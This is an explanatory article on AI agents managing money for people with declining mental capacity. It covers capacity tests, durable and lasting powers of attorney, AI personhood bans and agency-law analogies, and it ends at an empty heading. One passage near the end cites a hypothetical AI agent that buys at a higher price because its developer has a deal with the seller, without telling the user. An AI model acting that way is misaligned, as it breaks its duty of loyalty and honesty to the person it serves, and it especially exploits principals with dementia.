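# AI agents acting for people with dementia or declining mental capacity

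## Mental capacity, dementia and standing instructions to AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks, such as paying bills or moving money, for a person (its principal) without asking them to approve each step. A standing instruction is one the agent keeps carrying out until someone changes or ends it. Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life. It usually gets worse over years, so a standing instruction can remain in effect after the principal can no longer understand or cancel it.

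Ruth is 72 when she sets up such an agent. She tells it to pay her bills, give $200 a month to a charity, reinvest the rest of her income, and ask her before any payment over $2,000. At 78 she shows signs of dementia. She repeats questions, loses track of conversations, and on some days cannot explain what the agent does for her. The agent still follows her original instructions.

### How the law tests capacity

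Capacity, in law, is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales contains one of the clearest statements of the test. (Ruth's dollars put her in the United States, where each state has its own rules, but the questions that courts ask there overlap heavily with the English ones.) Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if they fail at any one of four tasks:

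- understanding the information relevant to the decision
- retaining that information
- using or weighing it in the course of deciding
- communicating the decision, by talking, sign language or any other means

Section 2 also requires the inability to come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so someone who decides badly out of haste or indifference does not lack capacity.

Three of the four tasks are easier than they sound. A person counts as understanding the information if they can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures. Remembering it for a short time can be enough, so a decision Ruth makes in the morning may be valid even if she has forgotten it by the evening. A blink can count as communication. Weighing is harder, because the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of failing to decide. Failing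 to decide matters a great deal with a standing instruction, because if Ruth does nothing about her charity gift, $200 will leave her account every month. To decide about the gift, she has to understand that it repeats as well as know whether she likes the charity.

The test applies to each decision separately, so a person can pass it for one and fail it for another on the same day. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the British mental health charity, gives moving into a care home as an example of a decision that may be too complicated for someone who can still make simpler ones. Ruth's instructions also differ in complexity. The gift involves a small sum and a cause she has known for years. Reinvesting the rest involves market risk, how long she can leave the money alone, and what her care may cost in five years. She could lose the capacity to revise her investments long before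 she loses the capacity to stop the gift.

The test also applies to a specific point in time. Section 2 refers to the person's ability "at the material time" and applies whether the impairment is permanent or temporary. A finding about Ruth's capacity in March therefore does not settle what she can decide in June.

The law presumes that people can make their own decisions, according to Cardiff University's summary of the Act. Anyone who argues otherwise in court must prove incapacity on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Others must take all practicable steps to help Ruth decide before treating her as unable to, and they may not infer incapacity merely from a choice they find unwise. If she raised her gift to $400 because a leaflet moved her, her children's disapproval would not show that she lacked capacity.

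A diagnosis does not settle the matter either, because section 2 rules out a finding of incapacity based merely on age, appearance or a medical condition. A diagnosis of dementia is good evidence that Ruth has the kind of impairment the Act requires, but she may still be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate her decision. Many people in the early stages can. According to Mind, friends and family can judge capacity for straightforward daily matters, while a doctor may have to do so for something like consent to medical treatment.

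### The course of dementia

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. Its early stage typically brings trouble with recent memory, planning and complicated tasks, and managing money is among the first abilities to suffer. In the middle stage, people need help with everyday tasks such as choosing clothes or preparing food. In the late stage, they need care around the clock and may lose most of their speech. The pace varies widely. According to the Alzheimer's Association, people diagnosed at 65 or older live four to eight years after diagnosis on average, and some live as long as twenty. Ruth's instructions could easily stay in effect for most of a decade after her decline begins.

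Mild cognitive impairment is less severe than dementia. Tests show a decline, but the person still manages daily life mostly without help. Some people with it develop dementia, some stay the same for years, and some improve.

Dementia and mild cognitive impairment are both common in old age. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US* (2022), Jennifer Manly and colleagues used detailed cognitive testing of nearly 3,500 Americans aged 65 and over, most of it from 2016. They estimated that 10% had dementia and another 22% had mild cognitive impairment. Dementia rose from about 3% of people in their late sixties to 35% of those aged 90 and over. The Alzheimer's Association's 2025 report puts Alzheimer's dementia alone at 5% of Americans aged 65 to 74, 13% of those aged 75 to 84, and 33% of those aged 85 and over. The two sources use different diagnostic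 criteria and their figures are not directly comparable, but on either set, a person who sets up an agent at 72 and keeps it for fifteen years has a substantial risk of developing dementia during that time.

The decline is rarely smooth. In dementia with Lewy bodies, a less common form, attention and alertness can fluctuate within hours. An infection, a new medicine or a hospital stay can bring on delirium, a sudden confusion that often lifts with treatment. People with dementia are especially prone to it. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding on another person's behalf must consider whether that person is likely to regain capacity for the matter and, if so, when. If a decision can wait until Ruth is over her infection, it usually should, but an agent set to act on the first of every month will act on that date anyway.

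### What AI agents can do with money

What a consumer agent can do in late 2026 depends mostly on who holds the money. Some products can only view accounts. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that American subscribers can connect to accounts at more than 12,000 institutions. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, and remember goals and obligations that the user mentions. It cannot change the accounts, so it could tell Ruth that her electricity bill had doubled but could not pay it.

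Other agents can spend money but ask the user first. One is Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent keeps working after the user closes the app, fills in forms, negotiates, and pays with a one-time card number. It checks with the user before a purchase, and a separate program on the same machine must approve anything it sends to the internet. Meta designed Muse for people with no technical experience, who presumably include many people Ruth's age.

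The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) went further in May, when it let customers connect outside AI agents to a trading account and a credit card. The agent gets a virtual card with a spending limit, and the customer chooses whether each purchase needs approval. Robinhood's examples include buying a pair of sneakers whenever the price drops below $300 and rebalancing a portfolio at regular intervals. Its help page *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without approval can place trades without the customer confirming them. The comparison site Finder puts take-up at about 200,000 trading accounts and notes that agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency as well as shares. Robinhood has also added agents inside its own app, with approvals switched on by default, and lists as "coming soon" a feature that would let them trade continuously or on a schedule.

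Large banks, by contrast, are restricting outside AI agents. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported that JPMorgan Chase blocks them from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab had also barred outside agents from moving money, as PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), although all four still let authorized services read balances. The ban may change because Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers and JPMorgan is building its own cash-management tool.

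None of these products handles Ruth's whole arrangement, but most of the parts are on sale. An agent with a Robinhood card could pay any of her bills that can be paid by card, and an agent with a trading account could invest what she deposits there. Her $2,000 rule is the weakest part. Robinhood's announcement describes approval for every card purchase or for none, along with an overall limit, so her threshold would exist only as an instruction to the agent, which might misread it.

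A bank's standing order will send the same sum to the same payee for decades, but an AI agent makes new choices under an old instruction. When Ruth's agent follows her instruction to "reinvest the rest", it makes a new purchase with a new amount each month, in market conditions she had not seen when she gave the instruction.

Developers have begun to record such advance permissions formally. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a technical standard that uses signed "mandates" as evidence of what the user authorized if a dispute arises. For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs a mandate beforehand that sets a budget, the allowed payees, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases, according to a summary by the payments company Eco. The standard recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. This suits a task like booking a flight, but paying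 Ruth's bills is ongoing, so she would have to sign again at intervals, and each renewal would be a new decision for which she might or might not have capacity. Her signature would show what she authorized on the day she signed, but not whether she still understands it.

### What dementia does to a principal's control

A principal normally controls an agent by watching what it does and changing its instructions when the results are wrong. The products above depend on this. Muse shows its user a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, lets the customer disconnect the agent with one tap, and makes customers responsible for "ensuring the agent is operating as intended". These controls are sensible for someone who reads the notifications and knows how to respond.

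Dementia weakens both abilities. To notice a mistake, Ruth has to remember what the agent was supposed to do and compare it with what it did. To correct the mistake, she has to remember that the agent exists, decide what she wants instead, and say so clearly enough that the agent will not misread her. She may manage one and not the other. She might see that her balance looks low and have no idea why, or she might give the agent three conflicting orders in a week because she has forgotten the first two.

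Her $2,000 rule has the same weakness. She wrote it so that the agent would ask her about large decisions, and at 78 it still does. But the rule is satisfied even if she approves a $4,000 roof repair because she says yes to everything, or refuses it because the question frightens her.

These problems can arise even when the agent works correctly. Suppose Ruth now needs a carer three mornings a week. An agent that follows her orders perfectly will keep putting her spare income into shares, because she told it to when she was 72 and well. If she still had capacity, she could change the order in a minute. An agent that pays every bill on time also means relatives won't see a pile of unpaid bills, which is one of the signs by which they notice a decline.

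Ruth's instructions can also help her by remaining in force, because they keep the heating on and the bills paid. This may let a person with early dementia live at home for longer, and Ruth may well have set up the agent with that in mind. An agent that stopped everything at the first confused message could do her more harm than one that carried on.

### Intact, uncertain and lost capacity

How an agent should treat an instruction depends on the principal's capacity to make the decision in question, which can be in one of three states.

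Capacity is *intact* when the principal can understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to the decision and communicate her choice, with help if necessary. Her current instructions then govern, even if they are foolish, and she can revoke an old instruction for any reason or none.

Capacity is *uncertain* when there is real evidence that Ruth may be unable to make the decision and nobody competent to judge has settled the question. She either can or cannot make the decision at that moment, but other people don't know which. A court resolves the doubt by applying the presumption of capacity and the balance of probabilities. An agent has no hearing or expert witnesses, and the next payment may be due on Friday. It may have to deal with unresolved doubt far more often than a court does.

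Capacity is *lost* when, on a proper assessment, the person more likely than not cannot make the decision, even with a suitable explanation and support. A human representative's authority continues after this point only if the law or the document that grants it makes it durable. Losing capacity does not end the person's own obligations. Under section 7 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, someone who lacks the capacity to contract for necessary goods or services must still pay a reasonable price for them, so somebody has to keep paying for her food and electricity.

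Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so Ruth can be in all three states at once. On a good morning at 78, she may be able to cancel her $200 gift, while her capacity to approve the roof repair is in doubt and she no longer has the capacity to choose investments. An infection could take away her ability to cancel the gift for two weeks, and antibiotics could restore it.

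## Durable powers of attorney

Suppose that Ruth, at 72, had asked her daughter instead of software to pay her bills and invest her savings. The daughter would be her agent in the legal sense, a person who acts on Ruth's behalf and under her control. Under the traditional common law, which judges in England, the United States and many other countries have developed case by case, the daughter's authority would end when Ruth lost capacity, even without an announcement or a court hearing. The rule still applies where no statute displaces it. In Hong Kong, according to CLIC's *Agency*, a guide from a legal information service, an ordinary agent's authority ends automatically if the person who appointed them later becomes mentally incapable.

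### Agents who did not know

The rule could make an agent liable even if they had done nothing wrong. Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, describes *Yonge v Toynbee*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1910. A man facing a defamation claim asked a firm of solicitors to defend him, then became insane before the claimant issued her writ. The solicitors did not know this, so they accepted the writ, entered an appearance and filed a defence. When they found out, they told the other side. The claimant asked the court to strike out everything the firm had done and to make it pay her costs. The lower courts struck out the defence but refused to make the firm pay, and the Court of Appeal then ordered it to do so.

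The judges held that the client's insanity had ended the firm's authority even though the firm was unaware of it. They then applied an 1857 case, *Collen v Wright*, under which anyone who deals with others as an agent implicitly promises that they have authority to do so. An agent without authority breaks that promise, even if they honestly believe they have it. Lawyers still disagree about how far this reasoning should extend. *An Unwarranted Approach* (Warents, 2025) argues that several recent English decisions were wrong to treat applications for costs against solicitors as claims for breach of this promise.

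Someone who deals with an agent may also not know that the principal has lost capacity. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy on his credit. After he became insane, she ordered boots and shoes, and when he recovered, the trader sued him for the price. The husband had to pay because the trader had received no warning of his insanity. The three judges disagreed about whether the wife's authority had ended.

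Higgins thought that much of the confusion came from using one word for both an agent's authority and the agent's power to bind the principal to outsiders. Authority is a matter between agent and principal, and the power to bind can outlast it. Ruth's daughter might have no right to sell her mother's shares after Ruth lost capacity, yet still bind Ruth to a sale by dealing with an unsuspecting buyer.

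A later English case distinguishes authority from the contract behind it. In *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2015), the Court of Appeal considered a claimant who had lost capacity during her lawsuit. She could no longer instruct her solicitors, but her contract with them survived, and they only had to wait until a court-appointed deputy could instruct them in her place. By the same reasoning, Ruth's contract with the company that runs her AI agent might continue while nobody has authority to instruct the agent.

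### Control as the reason for the rule

Meiklejohn (1986), in *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency*, bases the rule on the principal's control over the agent. An agent's acts bind the principal because she is exercising her own freedom of choice through someone else, which she can do only while she can understand what the agent does and approve or forbid it. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, gives much the same explanation. The principal directs the agent and can end the arrangement at any time, and incapacity removes both powers. Ruth, at 78, has lost much of her control over her AI agent in this way.

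Judges nevertheless upheld many transactions that should have been invalid under the rule. Meiklejohn's main example is *Campbell v. United States* (1981). In 1965 Lionel Campbell, then 62 and healthy, gave his son a power of attorney, a document that authorizes an agent to act for the person who signs it. Eleven years later Campbell had a cerebral haemorrhage and became incompetent. The next day his son used Campbell's money to buy a government bond with a face value of $200,000 for roughly $155,000. The bond paid only 3.5% interest and would not mature for 22 years, but the Treasury would accept it at face value to pay estate tax. Campbell died 23 days after the purchase. The government refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the purchase was ineffective because Campbell's incapacity had ended his son's authority. The court sided with the estate, which saved about $20,000.

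The court reached this result by distinguishing between kinds of incapacity. If a judge had already declared the principal incompetent, the agent's authority had ended, and the court suggested that a clearly permanent condition also ended it. If no judge had declared the principal incompetent and he might recover, the transaction stood unless he or his successors canceled it.

Meiklejohn objected to these distinctions. He argued that a person whom a court has declared incompetent may recover and approve what the agent did, and that judges can seldom be sure a condition is permanent. His main objection was that automatically invalidating the agent's acts deprives the principal of good bargains as well as bad ones. He cited a review of about 830 disputed contracts, which found that in at least half of those the courts enforced, enforcement either protected the person with the mental infirmity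 or did not really affect them.

This argument is persuasive for transactions that an agent has already completed, because a court can look at how they turned out, but it is a weaker reason to let an agent continue acting. The Campbell purchase looks clever because Campbell died within a month. If he had lived for ten years, he would have held a poor investment, and the court expressly left open what it would have decided then. Meiklejohn also acknowledges that when courts had to decide whether an agent should continue to represent an incompetent principal, they decided against it. In a 1934 California case, a man of 87 had authorized his son to run his business and then became incompetent. The court upheld an order barring the son from interfering with his father's property.

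He accepts that people may want an agent to continue after they lose capacity. But he argues that the law should honour the choice to appoint an agent whom nobody can effectively supervise only if the principal has gone through set formalities. These make her stop and think, and they leave evidence of what she decided. Durable powers of attorney follow this approach. A few taps on a phone by a 72-year-old thinking about convenience may not serve the same purposes.

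### When an agent only suspects decline

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the modern American version of the common-law rules. The Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts often follow its Restatements, though these are not statutes.

Section 3.08 keeps the old principle that an agent loses authority to do an act when the principal loses the capacity to do it, but makes it much less harsh. The agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. Under this rule, the solicitors in *Yonge v Toynbee* would have kept their authority at least until they learned of their client's condition.

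The rule applies to each act separately, as the capacity test does. Ruth could lose the capacity to choose investments, and her daughter could lose the authority to choose them for her but keep the authority to pay the gas bill. A temporary loss of capacity does not end the daughter's authority, even if she knows about it. For example, her authority would continue if an infection left Ruth confused for two weeks.

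If Ruth's daughter has noticed only repeated questions and lost threads of conversation, she does not have notice of a permanent loss of capacity, so she keeps her authority under section 3.08 and her duty under section 8.09 to follow her mother's lawful instructions. A neurologist's letter stating that Ruth can no longer manage investments and will not recover would probably end the daughter's authority to invest. Many cases will fall between these two, because under the Restatement an agent has notice of what she has reason to know as well as what she actually knows. The daughter could not keep her authority by leaving the letter unopened. If a court applied the same standard to an AI agent, it might have notice earlier than the daughter, because it processes every message Ruth sends, while the daughter may phone only on Sundays.

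Section 3.09(2) can end an agent's authority without any finding about capacity, when "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the action. Because Ruth now needs a carer, a daughter instructed to put all spare income into shares should conclude that Ruth would no longer agree, whether or not Ruth still has the capacity to say so. Suspected decline alone would not usually justify that conclusion, since a forgetful Ruth almost certainly still wants her electricity bill paid. An agent who suspects decline therefore has to consider whether each instruction's purpose still fits the principal's life.

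Revoking an agent's authority requires the least evidence. Under section 3.10, the authority ends when the principal communicates that it is over and the agent has notice of this, regardless of any earlier agreement between them. If Ruth tells her daughter to stop investing, her daughter cannot continue on the grounds that Ruth once promised to let her. The section does not address whether Ruth still had the capacity to revoke, which is a harder question.

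So an agent who merely suspects decline keeps her authority under section 3.08 but may already have lost some of it under section 3.09(2), and she should normally obey an order to stop. The same facts might leave the daughter free to pay the bills but not to buy more shares. Outsiders may not notice the difference, and under section 3.11 a broker who reasonably believes that the daughter still has authority can hold Ruth to the trades.

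### How durability became the default

At common law, an ordinary power of attorney expired when the principal lost capacity, which made it useless for the people who most needed one. The main alternatives were a trust, which people thought of as something for the wealthy, and guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to take over. Section 3.08(2) of the Restatement recognizes a third option, a written document giving an agent authority that begins when the principal loses capacity or continues despite the loss.

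Boxx dates the first American statute on durable powers of attorney to 1954, when Virginia allowed a power of attorney to continue after incapacity if the document said so. In 1964 a national body that drafts model laws for the states proposed a much more restrictive version. The principal had to sign before a judge, list her income and property, and file the document with a court clerk. The power could cover only small estates, and it ended if the property grew beyond the limit. States that adopted the model set limits from $3,000 to $60,000, except North Dakota, which set none.

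The same body dropped all of these restrictions from its Uniform Probate Code of 1969, and by 1983 every state had a statute on durable powers. Within thirty years, an arrangement that the drafters had thought needed a judge's approval had become a form people could sign at home. It was cheap and private and kept families out of court, but for the same reasons nobody routinely checked what the representative did.

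Under these statutes, durability still depended on the document's wording. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to durable powers of attorney* set out a typical requirement that the document state that later incapacity would not affect it, that it would take effect on incapacity, or something similar. If the document did not include such wording, the common-law rule applied.

Section 104 of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt, reversed the earlier default. Under the Act, a power of attorney is durable unless it expressly provides that the principal's incapacity ends it. The drafters assumed that most people want durability as protection against guardianship. *Understanding the Importance of POA Docs* (Beck and Davidson, 2025) explains that Kentucky has since adopted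 the new default.

The two defaults give opposite answers if the terms on which Ruth set up her AI agent do not mention incapacity. An analogy with ordinary agency suggests that the agent should stop when she loses capacity, while an analogy with the 2006 Act suggests that it should continue. The second analogy is weaker than it looks, because the Act's default applies to someone who has signed a document appointing a representative, and it comes with legal duties for that representative.

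The Act defines incapacity as an inability to manage property or business affairs. The usual cause is an impaired ability to take in information or to make or communicate decisions "even with the use of technological assistance". A person who is missing, in prison or stranded abroad also counts as incapacitated. Because the definition takes technology into account, someone like Ruth may not be incapacitated under the Act if she can follow her finances when software explains each bill in plain words, even though she could not do so without the software.

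Section 110 lists the events that end a power, including the principal's death, her revocation, and her incapacity if the power is not durable. Under section 110(c), a representative's authority continues however long ago the principal signed, unless the document sets an end date. A power that Ruth signed at 72 would still be valid when she was 85. A short expiry of the kind AP2 recommends could end the authority when she could no longer sign a new one. But if the power has no end date, nothing prompts anyone to check whether it still suits her.

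The Act also protects a representative who does not actually know that a non-durable power has ended because the principal lost capacity. If the representative acts in good faith, those acts still bind the principal. This goes further than the Restatement in reversing *Yonge v Toynbee*, because actual knowledge is harder to show than notice. The actual-knowledge test also gives a representative less reason to look for signs of decline.

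Under Section 110(f), a new power of attorney does not cancel an earlier one unless it says so, because a principal may want one person to have broad authority and another to handle a single house sale. An AI agent faces a similar problem when Ruth gives it an order that conflicts with an earlier one. If the agent assumes that her newest message replaces everything before it, a passing remark could undo a plan she made carefully.

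### What a representative must do

Durability keeps a representative's authority in force, and section 114 governs how she uses it. Section 114(a) requires her to act in good faith and stay within the authority the document grants. She must also follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as she actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. The document cannot remove these duties.

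Best interest is therefore the fallback. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws says in its comments that it put the person's expectations first because it preferred substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have decided. It considered this better protection for the self-determination of someone who has lost capacity.

The order affects whether Ruth's charity gift continues. A representative who looked only at her financial interest might well stop it, since that would save her $2,400 a year. A daughter who knows that Ruth has supported the charity for years and expects to continue should keep paying while Ruth can afford it. The daughter would need a document that expressly allows gifts, because a general grant of authority does not include them under the Act.

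An instruction can differ from what the person giving it expects. Ruth's instruction was to reinvest the rest of her income, but her daughter can reasonably infer that Ruth expected her own needs to come first, and can pay the carer before buying any more shares.

The daughter can follow only the expectations she knows about. The Act does not require Ruth to write them down, and the drafters valued the informality of powers of attorney because it lets a representative respond to changing circumstances. But they advised writing down any expectation that might look contrary to the principal's best interest, so that the representative can defend herself later. A wish to keep giving to charity while paying for care would be worth writing down.

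Section 114(b) adds duties that the principal can change or remove. Unless the document says otherwise, a representative must:

- act loyally for the principal's benefit and avoid conflicts of interest that would impair her impartiality
- use the care, competence and diligence that agents ordinarily use in similar circumstances
- keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions
- cooperate with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions
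- try to preserve the principal's estate plan, if she knows it and if doing so is consistent with the principal's best interest

A loyal representative may still benefit from acting for the principal. Most representatives are relatives who may share property with the principal or expect to inherit from her. Section 114(d) protects a representative who benefits incidentally while acting with care for the principal's best interest, though some representatives abuse this freedom.

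Software could meet the record-keeping duty more easily than most relatives could. But under section 114(h), a representative normally has to show the records only if a court orders it or if someone on a short list asks, such as the principal, a guardian or a government agency that protects the principal's welfare. If the principal no longer thinks to ask and nobody else on the list does, even perfect records may go unread.

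### Immediate and springing powers

Under section 109, a power of attorney takes effect when the principal signs it, unless she chooses a later date or event. A power that takes effect on a later event, usually the principal's incapacity, is called a springing power. Ruth might prefer one because she does not want her daughter to see her accounts while Ruth is still well.

The drafters favoured immediate powers. They reasoned that anyone Ruth would trust to act for her when she can no longer check should be trustworthy enough to hold the power now. In their comments, they cite a 2002 survey of lawyers in which 61% of respondents said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23% said springing powers, and 16% saw no trend. But 89% thought the law should allow springing powers, which the Act does.

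A springing power needs someone to decide that the event has happened. Section 109 lets the principal name that person, who may be the representative. If she names nobody, or the person she names cannot or will not decide, a physician or licensed psychologist can certify the incapacity in writing. The named person also gets access to the principal's medical information to make this decision, because a doctor bound by privacy law might otherwise refuse to discuss her condition.

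*Marcy Doolin v. David L. Owen* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 2025) shows how a springing power can fail. In 2015 Linda Miller signed a power of attorney that would take effect only on her disability "as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". On December 6, 2017, her representative used it to create and fund a trust that named Marcy Doolin as beneficiary. The next day, a court found Miller wholly disabled in managing her financial affairs. After she died in 2022, her brother, who was administering her estate, disputed the trust.

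Nobody could produce a written confirmation from Miller's personal physician dated before the trust. Doolin pointed to the disability judgment, an MRI report from September 2017 and another doctor's report. The trial court accepted that this evidence tended to show that Miller had been disabled when the representative acted. It still held that the trust was void from the beginning, because the power required her physician's written confirmation and had never taken effect without it. The appeal court agreed. Miller had signed another power in 2016 without this strict condition, but her representative had not used it to create the trust.

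For all that time Miller may have needed a representative but had one who could do nothing for her under the 2015 document. The condition was meant to stop anyone from using the power on their own judgment that she was no longer competent, and it did. A looser trigger would have taken effect sooner but been easier to misuse. The same trade-off would arise if Ruth told her AI agent to take orders from her daughter "if I become confused". That instruction is in effect a springing grant, and it does not say who decides whether she is confused or what evidence is enough.

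### Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the main check on a power of attorney comes at the beginning. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 created the lasting power of attorney, available since October 2007. It replaced the enduring power of attorney, which covered only property and money. A person can now make one lasting power for property and financial affairs and another for health and welfare.

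Under English law, the person making the power, called the donor, must have capacity when she signs. An independent certificate provider, who may be a professional or someone who has known her for at least two years, confirms that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her into it. She or her representative then registers it with the Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, for a fee of £92 per power. The document gives no authority until it is registered.

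Registration proves that the power exists, but not that the donor has since lost capacity. A representative can use a registered financial power while the donor still has capacity and agrees, unless she has restricted its use to when she lacks capacity. A health and welfare power applies only to decisions that she can no longer make. If Ruth had lived in England and registered an unrestricted financial power at 72, her daughter could have started by helping with the bills and gradually taken on more, without having to prove on a particular day that her mother had lost capacity.

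The English representative also follows a different standard. She must act in the donor's best interests, whereas section 114(a) of the American Act puts the principal's known expectations first. The two standards are closer than they sound, because anyone judging best interests under the Mental Capacity Act must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Both representatives would probably keep giving to Ruth's charity. They are more likely to disagree about an expectation that is clear but costly, such as a wish to keep supporting an adult son when money is running short.

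The Public Guardian can investigate a representative and refer serious concerns to the Court of Protection, which handles disputes under the Act. Since 2020, banks and other organizations have been able to view a summary of many registered powers online, using a code from the donor or representative. Some representatives still complain that banks demand extra proof of identity or refuse them online access.

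By 2023 the register held more than six million lasting powers, made by a smaller number of people because many make both types. The United States has no comparable count. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires only a signature and encourages notarization, so most American powers stay in a drawer or a lawyer's file until someone needs to use them.

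## Whether an AI system can hold legal authority

A durable power of attorney would let Ruth's daughter keep managing her mother's money after Ruth loses capacity. Ruth cannot give an AI agent the same authority, because American and English law reserve it for people and organizations. The software can still pay her bills, but legally it is a tool used by someone else, and it becomes unclear who the user is once Ruth can no longer use it herself.

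### Who counts as an agent

Section 1.04 of the Restatement limits principals and agents to individuals, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that, under an official comment, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment dates from 2006 and includes the words "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule as technology advances.

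The Uniform Power of Attorney Act leads to the same result through its definitions. Section 102 defines an agent as a person with authority to act for a principal. A person can be an individual, a corporation, a trust, a partnership, a government body "or any other legal or commercial entity". There is only a weak argument for counting software that buys and sells as a commercial entity. Everything else on the list can own property and be sued, and under other sections an agent can resign, earn a fee and pay damages.

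The Act accepts electronic documents and signatures, so Ruth could sign a valid power of attorney on her phone, as long as she names a person in it. If she named her AI agent first and her daughter as successor, the daughter could probably take over at once, because section 111 lets a successor act when the first choice "is not qualified to serve".

Under English law, only an adult can hold a lasting power of attorney, except that a trust corporation can hold one for property and money. For medical decisions, the American Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 2023 requires the decision-maker to be an "individual", which excludes companies as well as software.

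The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, rather than for a legal representative. Such a program can form a contract even if nobody knew what it was doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects these contracts as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person it would bind. A purchase by Ruth's AI agent can therefore bind Ruth. Neither statute gives the program a representative's duties towards her or settles whether it can still bind her after she loses capacity.

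### State bans on AI personhood

A legislature could in principle make an AI system a legal person, and the definitions above might then include it. The US states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's law, passed in 2022, was mostly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. Tennessee's more recent law deals with AI directly. According to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), it excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", and it passed the state House by 93 votes to 2.

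Utah is the clearest example of a state where an AI system cannot be an agent under a power of attorney. The Utah Code's *Definitions for chapter* (2025) follows the Uniform Act in defining an agent as a person, and a separate Utah statute bars AI systems from legal personhood. A Utah judge could not treat today's AI agents differently from the programs of 2006, even if the judge thought the difference was justified. The ban could still be overturned. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported in June that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, was challenging it as a breach of the separation of powers.

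Other states have considered similar bills. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, and Missouri's *HB 1769* would exclude them from the definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

AI Frontiers expects these laws to have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no legal rights or duties anyway. It mainly objects that the laws rule out letting AI systems own assets. A system with assets might respond to fines, and its victims could collect from it. But that would help Ruth only if her agent held enough money to repay her, and no product she could buy today works that way.

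The enacted bans also leave a gap. AI Frontiers points out that they do not address whether software can run a company, which is a legal person. Ruth might therefore appoint a company as her representative and have an AI system make all its decisions. The company would owe her the duties in section 114, and she could sue it, though she would recover little if it had no money. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would narrow the gap by barring AI systems from holding corporate office.

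### What agency law can teach about AI agents

Even if an AI agent is not an agent in law, the rules for human agents may help people design and regulate it. Kolt uses agency law this way without claiming that it applies directly. Some of the scholars he cites go further and would treat a program like a human agent whenever someone uses it like one. Others think this would make matters worse. Simon Chesterman, for example, notes that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority. If courts applied that rule to AI, the user might escape liability when the software had gone most badly wrong.

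Agency law is most useful when instructions are incomplete. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent has implied authority to choose one. If the person sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. Ruth's AI agent also has to fill gaps in her instructions, but it has no money to pay for a mistake.

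Kolt suggests that developers train AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that the agents ask when an instruction is unclear. Like Ruth's $2,000 rule, this works only while the principal's answers are reliable. The duty to tell a principal the facts she would want to know likewise protects her only if she can understand and use them.

Loyalty may be a more serious problem. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer, and someone with dementia is even less likely to.

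*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that conflicts of loyalty are built into AI agents. The companies that train and host the model, the app's developer and the user all shape what the agent does, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. On this view, an AI agent could not give a user undivided loyalty even if the law recognized it as a person. The threat of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation keeps many human agents honest but has no direct effect on software.

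Part of this argument goes too far. A lawyer who refuses to help a client commit fraud is following rules the client did not write, but is not being disloyal. A developer's rule against illegal transfers is not disloyal to Ruth for the same reason. A hidden commission would be disloyal, and the law could forbid it without requiring the software to obey her in everything.

The paper's positive proposal is more convincing. It rejects the idea that the AI could be a subagent, someone whom an agent appoints to help, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. The only plausible agent left is the company providing the service, which would take full responsibility for what the software does. But this depends on whose service it is. When a customer books a flight through an airline's own AI agent, the paper treats the customer as the other party to the deal. If Ruth used a cash-management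 tool her bank built, the tool might likewise be acting for the bank.

### Whether an AI could be a trustee

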